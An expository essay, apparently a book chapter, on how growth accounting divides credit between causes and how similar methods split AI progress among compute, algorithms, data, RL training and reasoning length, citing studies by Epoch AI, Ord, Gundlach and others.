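Growth accountants deal with this partly by following the path the economy actually took. Because data come at intervals, accountants update the income shares at each interval and link the results, a method called chaining. *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity* (Oulton, 2022) describes how statistical agencies have moved towards this practice. The United States adopted chaining for its national accounts in 1996, and in 2003 Britain began updating its weights annually instead of about every five years. Productivity researchers often use the Törnqvist index, which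 multiplies each input's logarithmic growth by the average of its income shares at the start and end of the year.

Oulton applied several such indices to official US industry data for 1987–2020. He regards them all as approximations to the Divisia index, which updates the weights continuously. Physicists similarly calculate heat flow as if matter were continuous, although they know it consists of molecules.

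Following the actual path of growth gives a definite split between capital and technology, but the split depends on the path as well as the total change. Two countries could begin and end with the same technology, capital and output, and technology could still get a larger share of the credit in one because it improved later there.

### When the path makes no difference

Growth accountants also measure growth in percentages or logarithms, which removes the problem completely when output equals A × K. If technology and capital each double, each gets half the credit whatever the path, like the seed and the pump that each doubled a harvest. Hulten (1973), in *Divisia index numbers*, worked out how far this result extends. As he later summarized it, the calculation gives a unique answer only if there is a production function whose marginal products equal the prices used. He also assumed constant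 returns, though an independent measure of the return on capital can replace that assumption.

Technical change must also be neutral, meaning that it raises output by the same percentage whatever the amounts of capital and labour. Here is an example in which it isn't. Suppose a firm's output is

Y = 20 / (1/(aK) + 1/L),

where a is the efficiency of its machines and L stays at 1. At first a and K are both 1, so output is 10. Better software then doubles the machines' efficiency, and the firm also doubles the number of machines. Output ends at 16. Either change alone would raise it to 13.3.

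If the software comes first, it raises output by a third with no change in inputs, so TFP rises by 33 percent. If the machines come first, the software raises output from 13.3 to 16, and TFP rises by only 20 percent. Measuring growth in logarithms doesn't remove the difference, because the software still gets 61 percent of the growth if it comes first and 39 percent if it comes second. The order matters because better software acts like extra capital, and extra capital adds less as it accumulates. Either doubling alone lowers capital's income share from one half to one third.

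One strange consequence, which Hulten describes, is that a firm's TFP index can rise even though its inputs, technology and output end up unchanged. Suppose the firm gets the software, buys the machines, loses the software and then sells the extra machines. It is back where it began, with an output of 10. But its TFP index rose by a third when it gained the software and fell by only a sixth when it lost it, so an index that started at 100 is now at 111. Repeating the cycle would raise it to 123.

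Real economies don't satisfy these conditions exactly. As Hulten explains, a whole economy has a production function only if every plant and firm has the same production function up to a constant multiplier. A bakery and a steelworks clearly don't meet this requirement. How much this matters depends on the case. In Solow's data, changing the order moves technology's share by about ten percentage points but still leaves it well over half.

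### Inputs that need each other

Small steps don't help when more of either input is useless without more of the other. Suppose a workshop has 10 machines and 10 operators, each machine needs exactly one operator, and the workshop produces 10 units an hour. Adding 10 machines or 10 operators alone leaves output unchanged, but adding both raises it to 20. These outputs are the numbers in the mortar-and-bricks table plus the 10 units the workshop already produced.

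The interaction still accounts for the whole increase when the change is small. Adding one machine or one operator alone leaves output unchanged, while adding one of each raises it by a unit. The marginal product of a machine isn't even well defined, because gaining a machine adds nothing while losing one reduces output by a unit.

Growth accounting still produces an answer. If the owner of the machines receives 30 percent of the income, it attributes 30 percent of the growth to capital. If a strike then reduces the owner's share to 20 percent, it will attribute only 20 percent of any further growth to capital, although the machines and operators work exactly as before. The calculation correctly shows that TFP hasn't changed, but its division of growth between capital and labour reflects only their shares of income.

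The economist Richard Nelson thought something similar was true of growth in general. He asked in the subtitle of a 1973 paper, *Recent Exercises in Growth Accounting*, whether growth accounting was a dead end, and he returned to the question in a 1981 review of productivity research. *Technology and Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarizes the later argument. If capital, education and technology are complements, growth in one makes the others more productive, so dividing the credit makes little sense. For example, new equipment often brings new technology into factories, and educated workers help it spread.

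Growth can be divided between capital and technology even when they are complements. If output is A × K, more capital makes every improvement in technology more valuable. Yet if technology (A) and capital (K) both double, each contributes exactly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, whatever path they take. That half doesn't tell us what would have happened without one of them. Output rises from 1 to 4 when both double, but would have risen only to 2 if just one had. Each was therefore necessary for two of the three extra units, and these fractions add up to 133 percent, much like the attributable fractions for smoking and asbestos.

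Growth accountants can reply that they never meant to answer that question. Barro calls growth accounting a preliminary step, to be followed by an explanation of why the inputs and technology grew. He says it is most useful when the causes of growth in inputs are largely independent of the causes of technical change. Nelson notes that as early as 1952 Abramovitz wrote about the "immediate determinants" of output and said that a satisfactory theory would have to explain what lay behind them.

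Barro's defence of the arithmetic is reasonable, but its condition often fails. Abramovitz, in *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, argued that growth accounts are misleading even as descriptions of the immediate sources of growth. In the United States, capital seems to have contributed a great deal to growth in the nineteenth century. He attributed this to the technology of the time, which required larger-scale production and more physical capital. In the twentieth century, new technology required education and research instead, so the accounts credited growth to them. He added that capital accumulation also led to technical progress.

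### Capital that grows because technology does

Suppose output per worker grows by 2 percent a year, capital per worker grows at the same rate, and capital's income share is one third. Standard growth accounting then attributes one third of the growth in output per worker, or 0.67 percentage points, to capital and the other 1.33 points to TFP.

But capital may be growing only because technology is. If people invest a fixed fraction of their income, they buy more machines when better technology raises that income. Capital is then a *mediator*, a variable through which technology produces part of its effect. Similarly, RL training may improve a model's answers partly by making its reasoning longer.

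In 1997 Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare used a method that credits this induced capital to technology. They measured capital by its ratio to output instead of its amount per worker. To see how this works, write output per worker as

y = A × k^(1/3),

where k is capital per worker. Since k equals the capital-output ratio, K/Y, multiplied by y, we can substitute for k and solve for y:

y = A^(3/2) × (K/Y)^(1/2).

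In the example, capital and output grow at the same rate, so K/Y is constant and contributes nothing. A grows by 1.33 percent a year, and multiplying this by 3/2 gives the full 2 percent. Technology's share is now 100 percent and capital's is zero, although the data and production function are the same.

The two methods make different assumptions about capital. The standard method calculates how fast output per worker would have grown if technology had advanced as it did but capital per worker had stayed the same, which is 1.33 percent a year. Accounting by the capital-output ratio instead assumes that people invested just enough to keep capital in proportion to output as technology advanced, which gives growth of 2 percent a year.

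If technology stopped advancing, output per worker would rise for a while and then stop growing. Suppose people always invest 24 percent of output and 6 percent of capital wears out each year. While output grows by 2 percent a year, capital settles at 3 times annual output, because replacing what wears out and adding 2 percent takes 8 percent of the capital stock, or 24 percent of output. Without advances in technology, capital would keep growing until replacing what wears out took all the investment, which happens at 4 times annual output. Output per worker would rise by a factor of the square root of 4/3, or about 15 percent in total.

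The standard method's figure of 0.67 percent a year for capital would be misleading here. To keep capital per worker growing by 2 percent a year without new technology, people would have to invest an ever larger fraction of output, because each new machine would add less output than the last. That fraction would rise from 24 percent to about 47 percent after 50 years.

Accounting by the capital-output ratio can still give capital credit for growth. If investment rose permanently from 24 to 30 percent of output while technology kept advancing, capital would rise from 3 to 3.75 times output. Output per worker would eventually be about 12 percent higher than otherwise, and the method would credit all of that increase to capital. It separates growth due to investing a larger fraction of income from growth due to having more income to invest.

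Hulten points out that if technology works by making labour more efficient, dividing the residual by labour's income share measures that improvement without path dependence. In the example, dividing 1.33 percent by two thirds gives 2 percent, the same as Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare's method.

Crediting all the induced capital to technology is a good way to assess what would be lost if research stopped, but a poor way to decide whether to tax investment, because technology can raise output through new machines only if someone buys them. It also doesn't make technology an ultimate cause, since advances in technology have their own causes, which may include investment.

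Barro works through this last possibility with a model by Paul Romer, in which firms learn by investing and their knowledge spreads to other firms. A firm that buys a machine raises other firms' output as well as its own but receives only part of the gain, so capital's income share understates its effect. Suppose the number of workers is constant and a 1 percent rise in the country's capital adds an extra 0.2 percent to output through shared knowledge (an invented figure). Capital growth of 2 percent then adds another 0.4 points to output growth, which the standard method would wrongly count as TFP. Counting those points as capital's raises its contribution from 0.67 to 1.07 points, more than half of the total.

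Income shares don't measure the size of this effect, because firms don't get paid for the knowledge that others pick up from them. Checking whether TFP grows faster when capital does isn't enough to estimate it either, because the same pattern would appear if better technology led firms to invest more, as in the example above. To tell the two explanations apart, an economist would need to find something that changed investment without directly changing technology, such as an unexpected tax cut for firms that buy machines.

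## Compute and algorithms: dividing the progress of language models

Unlike economists who study growth, researchers who study AI progress can train an old algorithm with today's *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and see how well it performs. But training at the scale of the largest models is extremely expensive, so the best-known estimates come from statistical analyses of existing models.

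### Effective compute

These estimates treat algorithms much as growth accounting treats technology. If C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, performance depends on their product, which researchers call *effective compute*:

performance = F(A × C).

An algorithm that needs half as much training compute as its predecessor to reach the same performance doubles A. Its *compute-equivalent gain* is 2, because the predecessor would need twice as much training compute to match it.

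As with technology and capital, the shares credited to algorithms (A) and compute (C) don't depend on which we change first if we measure effective compute in logarithms. This works only if an algorithm's gain is the same at every scale. The method also divides only the growth in effective compute, not the improvement in performance.

### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, wanted to divide performance itself. They studied models that name the object in a photograph, and they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Taking AlexNet, a model from 2012, as the baseline, they fitted the formula

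accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is a curve that flattens as it approaches 1. Here c rises with a model's date and the logarithm of its compute, while d rises with its date and the logarithm of the number of training images. The date stands in for better algorithms.

Because the curve flattens, an improvement adds less accuracy when it follows another. The table below uses their fitted numbers to predict the effect of eight years of better algorithms and a thousandfold increase in compute, with the number of training images held constant.

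| | 2012 algorithms | 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| **AlexNet's compute** | 60.7% | 78.4% |
| **1,000 times as much** | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Algorithms add 17.7 of the 23.3 percentage points if we count them before compute and 9 if we count them after, so their share is either 76 or 39 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, which average over the possible orders. In this example, that gives algorithms 57 percent.

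They applied this method to pairs of well-known models, dividing the credit for the improvement from one to the other. Algorithms got between 25 and 71 percent of the credit, compute mostly between 30 and 55 percent, and larger datasets the rest. Algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute in the later ones.

Erdil and Besiroglu also repeated the calculation in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error rate, and no algorithm share changed by more than 1.4 points. In the example, the Shapley share rises from 57 to 58 percent. These small changes support the averages, but the shares still depend on order, so averaging is still necessary. In log-odds, algorithms get 69 percent if they come first and 46 percent if they come second.

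They also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This estimate depends on the target accuracy. It was 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy but less than one month for 88 percent, because early algorithms might need almost unlimited compute to reach the accuracy of recent ones.

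### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models. They measured performance by *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and started from a known formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the date, then chose the growth rates that best fitted the data.

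Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight to nine months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. In the published version, they gave a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months.

They then divided the progress in two ways. Extrapolating their halving time over 2014–2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58 percent of that growth.

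The other way was to calculate Shapley values for the improvement in *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. This gave compute 60 to 95 percent of the credit and algorithms 5 to 40 percent, depending on the models compared. Compute here includes growth in both model size and training data.

| From | To | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
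| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that read text one word at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaced them and became the basis of modern language models. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

They were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure. No comparison in their data showed a gain even half that large, and they warned that some innovations might help only at certain scales. Their study is also dated because it covered only pre-training, not RL training or longer reasoning.

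### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with *ablation* experiments on a small, 3.6-million-parameter transformer. In each, they replaced a modern component with an older one, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

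Most components made little difference. The schedule for adjusting the learning rate changed the compute needed by less than 5 percent, and a newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17. The largest single gains were about 1.9.

The gains also overlapped. The separate gains from four components multiply to 3.43, but a transformer with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Each ablation measures what a component adds when the others are already in place, so in logarithms the four separate gains add up to 432 percent of the joint gain, much as the attributable fractions for smoking and asbestos added up to 164 percent.

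Together, the innovations tested in the ablations accounted for a gain of less than a factor of 10. Gundlach and colleagues used other studies to estimate the gains from further innovations, which accounted for less than another factor of 10. This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

They found much of the rest when they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a better loss of 4.4.

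The transformer's advantage grows because extra compute helps it more. In the fitted curves, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. To match the transformer, an LSTM's compute must grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

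The second large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that following the Chinchilla advice makes little difference at about 10^20 operations but gives a roughly tenfold gain at the largest scales.

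With both changes included, the explained gain reached 6,930-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 89 percent of this gain came from *scale-dependent* innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. A later revision lowered the total to 3,360-fold.

Both totals rely on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, while the largest models in the analysis used about 10^23. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by up to a quarter, the revised total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale was less sensitive to these changes than the total was.

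### One algorithm, two gains

Suppose a new algorithm has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at a small scale and 20 at a scale a thousand times larger. The table shows how much compute the old algorithm would need to match each combination.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **1 unit of compute** | 1 | 2 |
| **1,000 units of compute** | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The algorithm multiplies effective compute by 2 if it comes before the extra compute and by 20 if it comes after, so its credit changes tenfold with the order. Taking logarithms doesn't remove the problem, because the algorithm's share of the total is 7 percent in the first order and 30 percent in the second. The same problem arose with the firm whose software acted like extra capital.

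The rate of progress also depends on the *reference algorithm*, the one we compare the others with. Suppose developers adopt the new algorithm in 2018 and increase compute a thousandfold over the next seven years without changing anything else. Efficiency rises from 2 to 20, or 39 percent a year, when compared with the old algorithm, but doesn't rise at all when compared with the new one.

Gundlach and colleagues give a real example, a series of modern transformers trained with ever more compute. All use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which only part of the model processes each word. Their gain over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2.

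That zero may be wrong, because it depends on mixture-of-experts having the same gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20. Larger experiments could settle how the gain changes with scale, but no experiment could settle whether we should compare new models with LSTMs or with ordinary transformers.

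Forethought also shows how much the choice of compute scale matters. According to figures from Gundlach and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 when measured at the growing compute of the largest models, but only 155-fold at a fixed 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even the smaller gain comes almost entirely from one change, the switch to transformers.

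### What the earlier method measured

Steven Byrnes argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the eight-month halving time was mostly an artifact of the method. He imagined developers switching to transformers in 2018 and then only adding compute. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold by 2025, he wrote, the method would yield an estimate of tenfold algorithmic improvement over that period, even though nobody had improved the algorithms.

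A commenter doubted that the method would do this. The data include models of many sizes from each period, so if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fitted formula should show no progress. They added that dates and compute are strongly correlated in the data, which makes the results very noisy. Byrnes replied that he wasn't claiming anyone had made a mistake, only that the procedure's result is easy to misunderstand.

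Ho and colleagues re-estimated the rate of progress without any transformers, so the transformers' growing advantage could no longer affect the result. The central estimate was 8.8 months, almost the same as before. This would count against Byrnes if the estimate were precise, but removing the transformers roughly halved the data, and the new confidence interval was too wide to rule out no progress at all.

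In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, largely accepted the criticism. He said that in the older picture, each innovation shifts the line relating compute to capability without changing its slope. If some innovations make the line steeper, adding compute will look like further algorithmic progress.

Ho still had doubts about the new explanation. He called the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic and noted that capabilities had improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent innovations can't easily explain that, but better training data might. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. That estimate includes improvements made after pre-training, so it doesn't measure the same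 thing as the threefold yearly gain in the 2024 study.

Others objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested too few innovations. One commenter on Byrnes's post counted more than 40 in the field, including many from recent Chinese models. A member of the research team replied that the team wanted to explain progress between 2012 and early 2023, so it deliberately left out later innovations.

### Better data or better algorithms

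In these studies "algorithms" usually means everything except compute, much as total factor productivity includes everything except measured inputs. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the label is misleading, because much of the progress that compute doesn't explain comes from better training data. Ho and colleagues had acknowledged that their method couldn't separate better data from better algorithms.

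*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that tried to separate the effects of training recipes and data. The experimenters chose a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

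The post concludes that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variance in test scores. But its joint estimate suggests that they are not. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year when both improved, or about 15 over six years, whereas independent gains of 12 from data and 3.7 from recipes would multiply to 44. If we credit data with the full 12, its share of the joint gain is 92 percent on a log scale. If we first credit recipes with their 3.7, data gets only 52 percent. An additive formula can evidently explain most of the variance while leaving the shares very uncertain, as Lewontin argued about genes and environment.

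Data still gets at least half the credit either way, though perhaps only for small models. The post suggests that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to also learn from worse text. It also says that better recipes may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models would not show.

### Facts and conventions

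Some of these disagreements are about facts. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that Ho and colleagues treated all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given time. Developers with better algorithms may compete with less training data. A statistical fit that ignores this will underestimate how much data helps and overestimate the contribution of the passage of time.

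There is some evidence that this happened. Experiments that held algorithms fixed put β, which measures how quickly loss falls as training data increases, at about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. They divide by β to calculate the rate of progress, so by Whitfill's rough calculation their rate could be nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from eight months to six years.

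The bias could also go the other way if developers with the best algorithms have the largest datasets. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year appeared as 93 percent under one assumption about developers and as 16.5 percent under the opposite one. Whitfill recommends experiments that vary compute and algorithms separately, which would settle the question under any convention for dividing the credit.

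*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with similar training compute and found that their capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale. It had too few starting models of different sizes to test whether algorithmic gains depend on compute, so more data would help here too.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. A reader replied on the forum LessWrong that the result came mainly from including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Almost any later model of the same capability will therefore look efficient by comparison.

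The reader accepted that this was true of catching up with such models, but it wasn't the rate at which the most efficient algorithms improve, which earlier studies had tried to measure. An estimate of how soon competitors can match a new model should probably start from the most capable models, and a study of algorithms should start from the most efficient ones.

Which improvements count as algorithmic is also partly a matter of convention. In an example from Byrnes, a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and utilization falls to 40 percent because they are hard to connect, until its engineers restore it to 60. We could credit the engineers with a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, or say that the company has more compute. Either is reasonable, but multiplying the 1.5-fold gain by the full increase in chips would count the same improvement twice.

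RL training further blurs the line between data and algorithms. A commenter on Byrnes's post observed that the tasks developers write for RL training would be useless without the training method. The method also needs suitable tasks to train on. Millidge adds that RL training began to work partly because base models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Some of the credit for RL training could therefore go to the text those models were trained on.

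## RL training and reasoning length: two splits of the same gain

In 2025, two analyses used the same models and test scores to divide a gain between RL training and longer reasoning. One attributed about half the gain to each cause. The other attributed between 63 and 92 percent of it to longer reasoning, depending on the test.

### An even split

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published the first analysis, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, in August 2025. They compared the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model has an optional extended thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, up to a limit such as 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

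Ho and Berg assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was just 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, because Anthropic had described 3.7 without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of 3.5. On that assumption, any improvement over 3.5 without extended thinking comes from the training, and any further improvement with extended thinking comes from longer reasoning.

They measured both improvements as compute-equivalent gains, using pre-training compute. To estimate these gains, they fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its pre-training compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the older model's compute.

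The gains from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet were equivalent to multiplying effective compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Dividing the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it gives the part due to longer reasoning, which was roughly equal to the part due to training. If the total is 10, each part multiplies effective compute by about 3.2. The split is even in logarithms, but on a linear scale training raises effective compute from 1 to 3.2 and longer reasoning raises it from 3.2 to 10, so training gets 24 percent of the increase.

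Ho and Berg called their estimates highly uncertain. They had few data points, and they ignored other improvements in algorithms, which could change the fitted curve. The gains also varied between benchmarks. With the largest thinking budget, 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a set of competition mathematics problems as on a set of science questions. On about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, reasoning models were essentially no better than their non-reasoning counterparts, so there was no gain to divide between RL training and reasoning length.

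### A split that favours length

Ho and Berg had pointed out that some of the improvement they credited to training could come from length, because even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet reasons in its visible answer and writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. In October 2025, Ord tried to correct for this.

Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. The points lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of length added about the same number of percentage points. He then extended the line back to the number of tokens that 3.5 Sonnet writes, to estimate how well 3.7 Sonnet would do with answers of that length. He called the gap between this estimate and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score the "RL boost", and credited the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

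| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Longer reasoning (points) | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the 28-point gain required up to 30 times as many tokens per answer. Ord concluded that most of the benefit comes with a cost every time someone uses the model.

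### Why the answers differ

The two analyses divide the gain at different points and measure it in different units. A rough calculation for Mock AIME shows how much each difference matters.

Ho and Berg divide the gain at 3.7 Sonnet's score without extended thinking, while Ord divides it at the score estimated for answers as short as 3.5 Sonnet's. By Ord's figures, 3.7 Sonnet gains about 30 percentage points on AIME problems for each tenfold increase in tokens, so writing two to three times as many tokens would add 9 to 14 points. If we count those points as training, as Ho and Berg do, training accounts for 13 to 18 of the 49 points (27 to 37 percent) instead of 4 (8 percent).

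The rest of the difference comes from the units. Ho and Berg's curve is flat near the bottom, so a gain of a few points there takes as much extra compute as a much larger gain in the middle. Suppose 3.5 Sonnet scored 8 percent on Mock AIME, so that Ord's RL boost raises the score to 12 percent and longer reasoning raises it to 57. If the curve is logistic, equal steps in log-odds multiply compute by the same factor. The rise from 8 to 12 percent is then 17 percent of the total gain in log compute, but 8 percent in percentage points.

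| RL training's share on Mock AIME | In percentage points | In log compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Divided at 3.5 Sonnet's length** | 8% (Ord) | 17% |
| **Divided at 3.7 Sonnet's length without extended thinking** | 27–37% | 41–52% (Ho and Berg's method) |

Changing both the dividing point and the units therefore turns Ord's 8 percent into roughly half. The assumed starting score doesn't matter much, since any score from 5 to 12 percent would put the last figure between 37 and 56 percent.

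Ord's dividing point is better for measuring what RL training adds at a fixed cost per answer, because Ho and Berg's method counts some of the gain from longer reasoning as a gain from training. Whether to measure the gain in percentage points or log compute is a matter of convention.

Both analyses count RL training first and longer reasoning second, so neither shows what long reasoning would have done for 3.5 Sonnet without the training. Both also assume that 3.5 Sonnet was the base model for 3.7. Ord argued that any other improvements in 3.7's base model would only strengthen his conclusion, because they would account for part of the apparent RL boost. He is right about the boost, but a better base model might also have made long reasoning more productive, and then some of the credit he gave to length would belong to the base model.

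Another weakness of Ord's method is that it extrapolates 3.7 Sonnet's score at the length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers, because 3.7 Sonnet never produced answers that short in these data. Ord acknowledged that the line can't stay straight as accuracy approaches 0 or 100 percent. An S-shaped curve flattens near zero, which would make the estimated RL boost on Mock AIME larger. He tried such curves and found the boost was still much smaller than the gain from length.

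Length's share also depends on how much longer the reasoning is. On MATH level 5, a thirtyfold increase in tokens added 28 points. On the same straight line, a threefold increase would add only about 9, and length would account for 60 percent of the gain instead of 82, with the same model and training.

### A rate of exchange

In his next essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord asked how much more RL training it would take to match a given increase in reasoning length. He started with two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. One shows accuracy on AIME problems rising with RL training compute, and the other shows it rising with *inference compute*, the compute used to produce each answer.

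Both charts cover roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while more RL training raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points for inference and 16 for RL training. RL training needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so by this estimate, 10,000 times as much RL training raises accuracy about as much as 100 times as much inference compute.

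Near the middle of the accuracy range, we can write this as

accuracy = constant + 30 × log₁₀(inference compute) + 15 × log₁₀(RL compute),

with the last coefficient rounded to make it half of the other. Multiplying RL compute by some factor then has the same effect as multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor. Ten times as much RL training should be worth about three times as many tokens.

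Ord checked this against later models. A chart from the launch of OpenAI's o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold over the training of o1 and then o3, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, as the formula predicts.

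GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. Ord thought this fit the pattern, but he had to assume that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL training as o3, so it is weak confirmation. He had also warned in his earlier essay that comparisons between released models include improvements unrelated to RL. If o3 benefited from such improvements, its extra RL training contributed less than the comparison suggests.

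This comparison is a *marginal rate of exchange*, meaning how much more of one cause would have the same effect as a given increase in the other, starting from a particular state. It can be well defined even when the causes have no definite shares of a past effect. For example, if a cannon's barrel is at 30 degrees, raising it by one degree adds about 2 percent to the distance of the shot, and so does firing the ball 1 percent faster. For a small change from that state, one degree is worth 1 percent of speed, even though we can't say how many metres of the shot came from its speed and how many from its angle.

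The rate depends on the starting point. At 45 degrees, raising the barrel further doesn't increase the distance. If each machine needs one operator, adding only machines or only operators achieves nothing, so there is no useful rate in either direction.

A developer choosing between more RL training and longer reasoning needs to know what each would cost, as well as the rate of exchange between them. In Ord's example, the tenfold increase in RL training from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pre-training compute, or by about 9 percent. Getting the same improvement from longer reasoning would triple the cost of every answer. RL training is clearly the better choice here, although it is less efficient by Ord's measure. Once developers spend as much compute on RL as on pre-training, however, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5.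 Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025.

Because the formula's two terms add up, it can divide the gain into shares when more RL training shifts the line that relates accuracy to length without changing its slope. If a developer increased both kinds of compute tenfold, RL training would get a third of the gain and inference two thirds, whichever was increased first. Ord thought the slope usually stayed the same, judging by results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. But RL training also extends the line by letting models make productive use of longer reasoning, and the formula doesn't provide a way to divide the credit for gains beyond the length at which a less trained model would have stopped improving.

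### Epoch AI's objections

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replied that the 10,000-fold figure rests on little evidence. Ord had read the slopes off a few data points, on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. The missing figures are the less serious problem, because the November 2025 version of Ord's essay includes a copy of the o1 chart with relative compute marked on it. That chart confirms the hundredfold range, which Ord had inferred from the spacing of the axis when he first posted the essay in October.

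The small number of data points remains a problem, and OpenAI may have since found better training methods. Epoch AI pointed to experiments in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used alternative. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show what OpenAI could achieve. But the rate of exchange is very sensitive to the slope. If the RL line were twice as steep, it would be as steep as the inference line, and matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take a hundredfold increase in RL training instead of a 10,000-fold increase.

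Ord also used the rate to estimate how much more RL training would match the gain from a step between major generations of pre-trained models, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. He assumed that each step used about 100 times as much pre-training compute, and cited two studies suggesting that this improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times as much inference. Squaring 1,000 gives a millionfold increase in RL training. With the steeper slope, the increase would be 1,000-fold. Because the estimate depends so heavily on one uncertain slope, it isn't a reliable basis for predicting when more RL training will stop being worthwhile.

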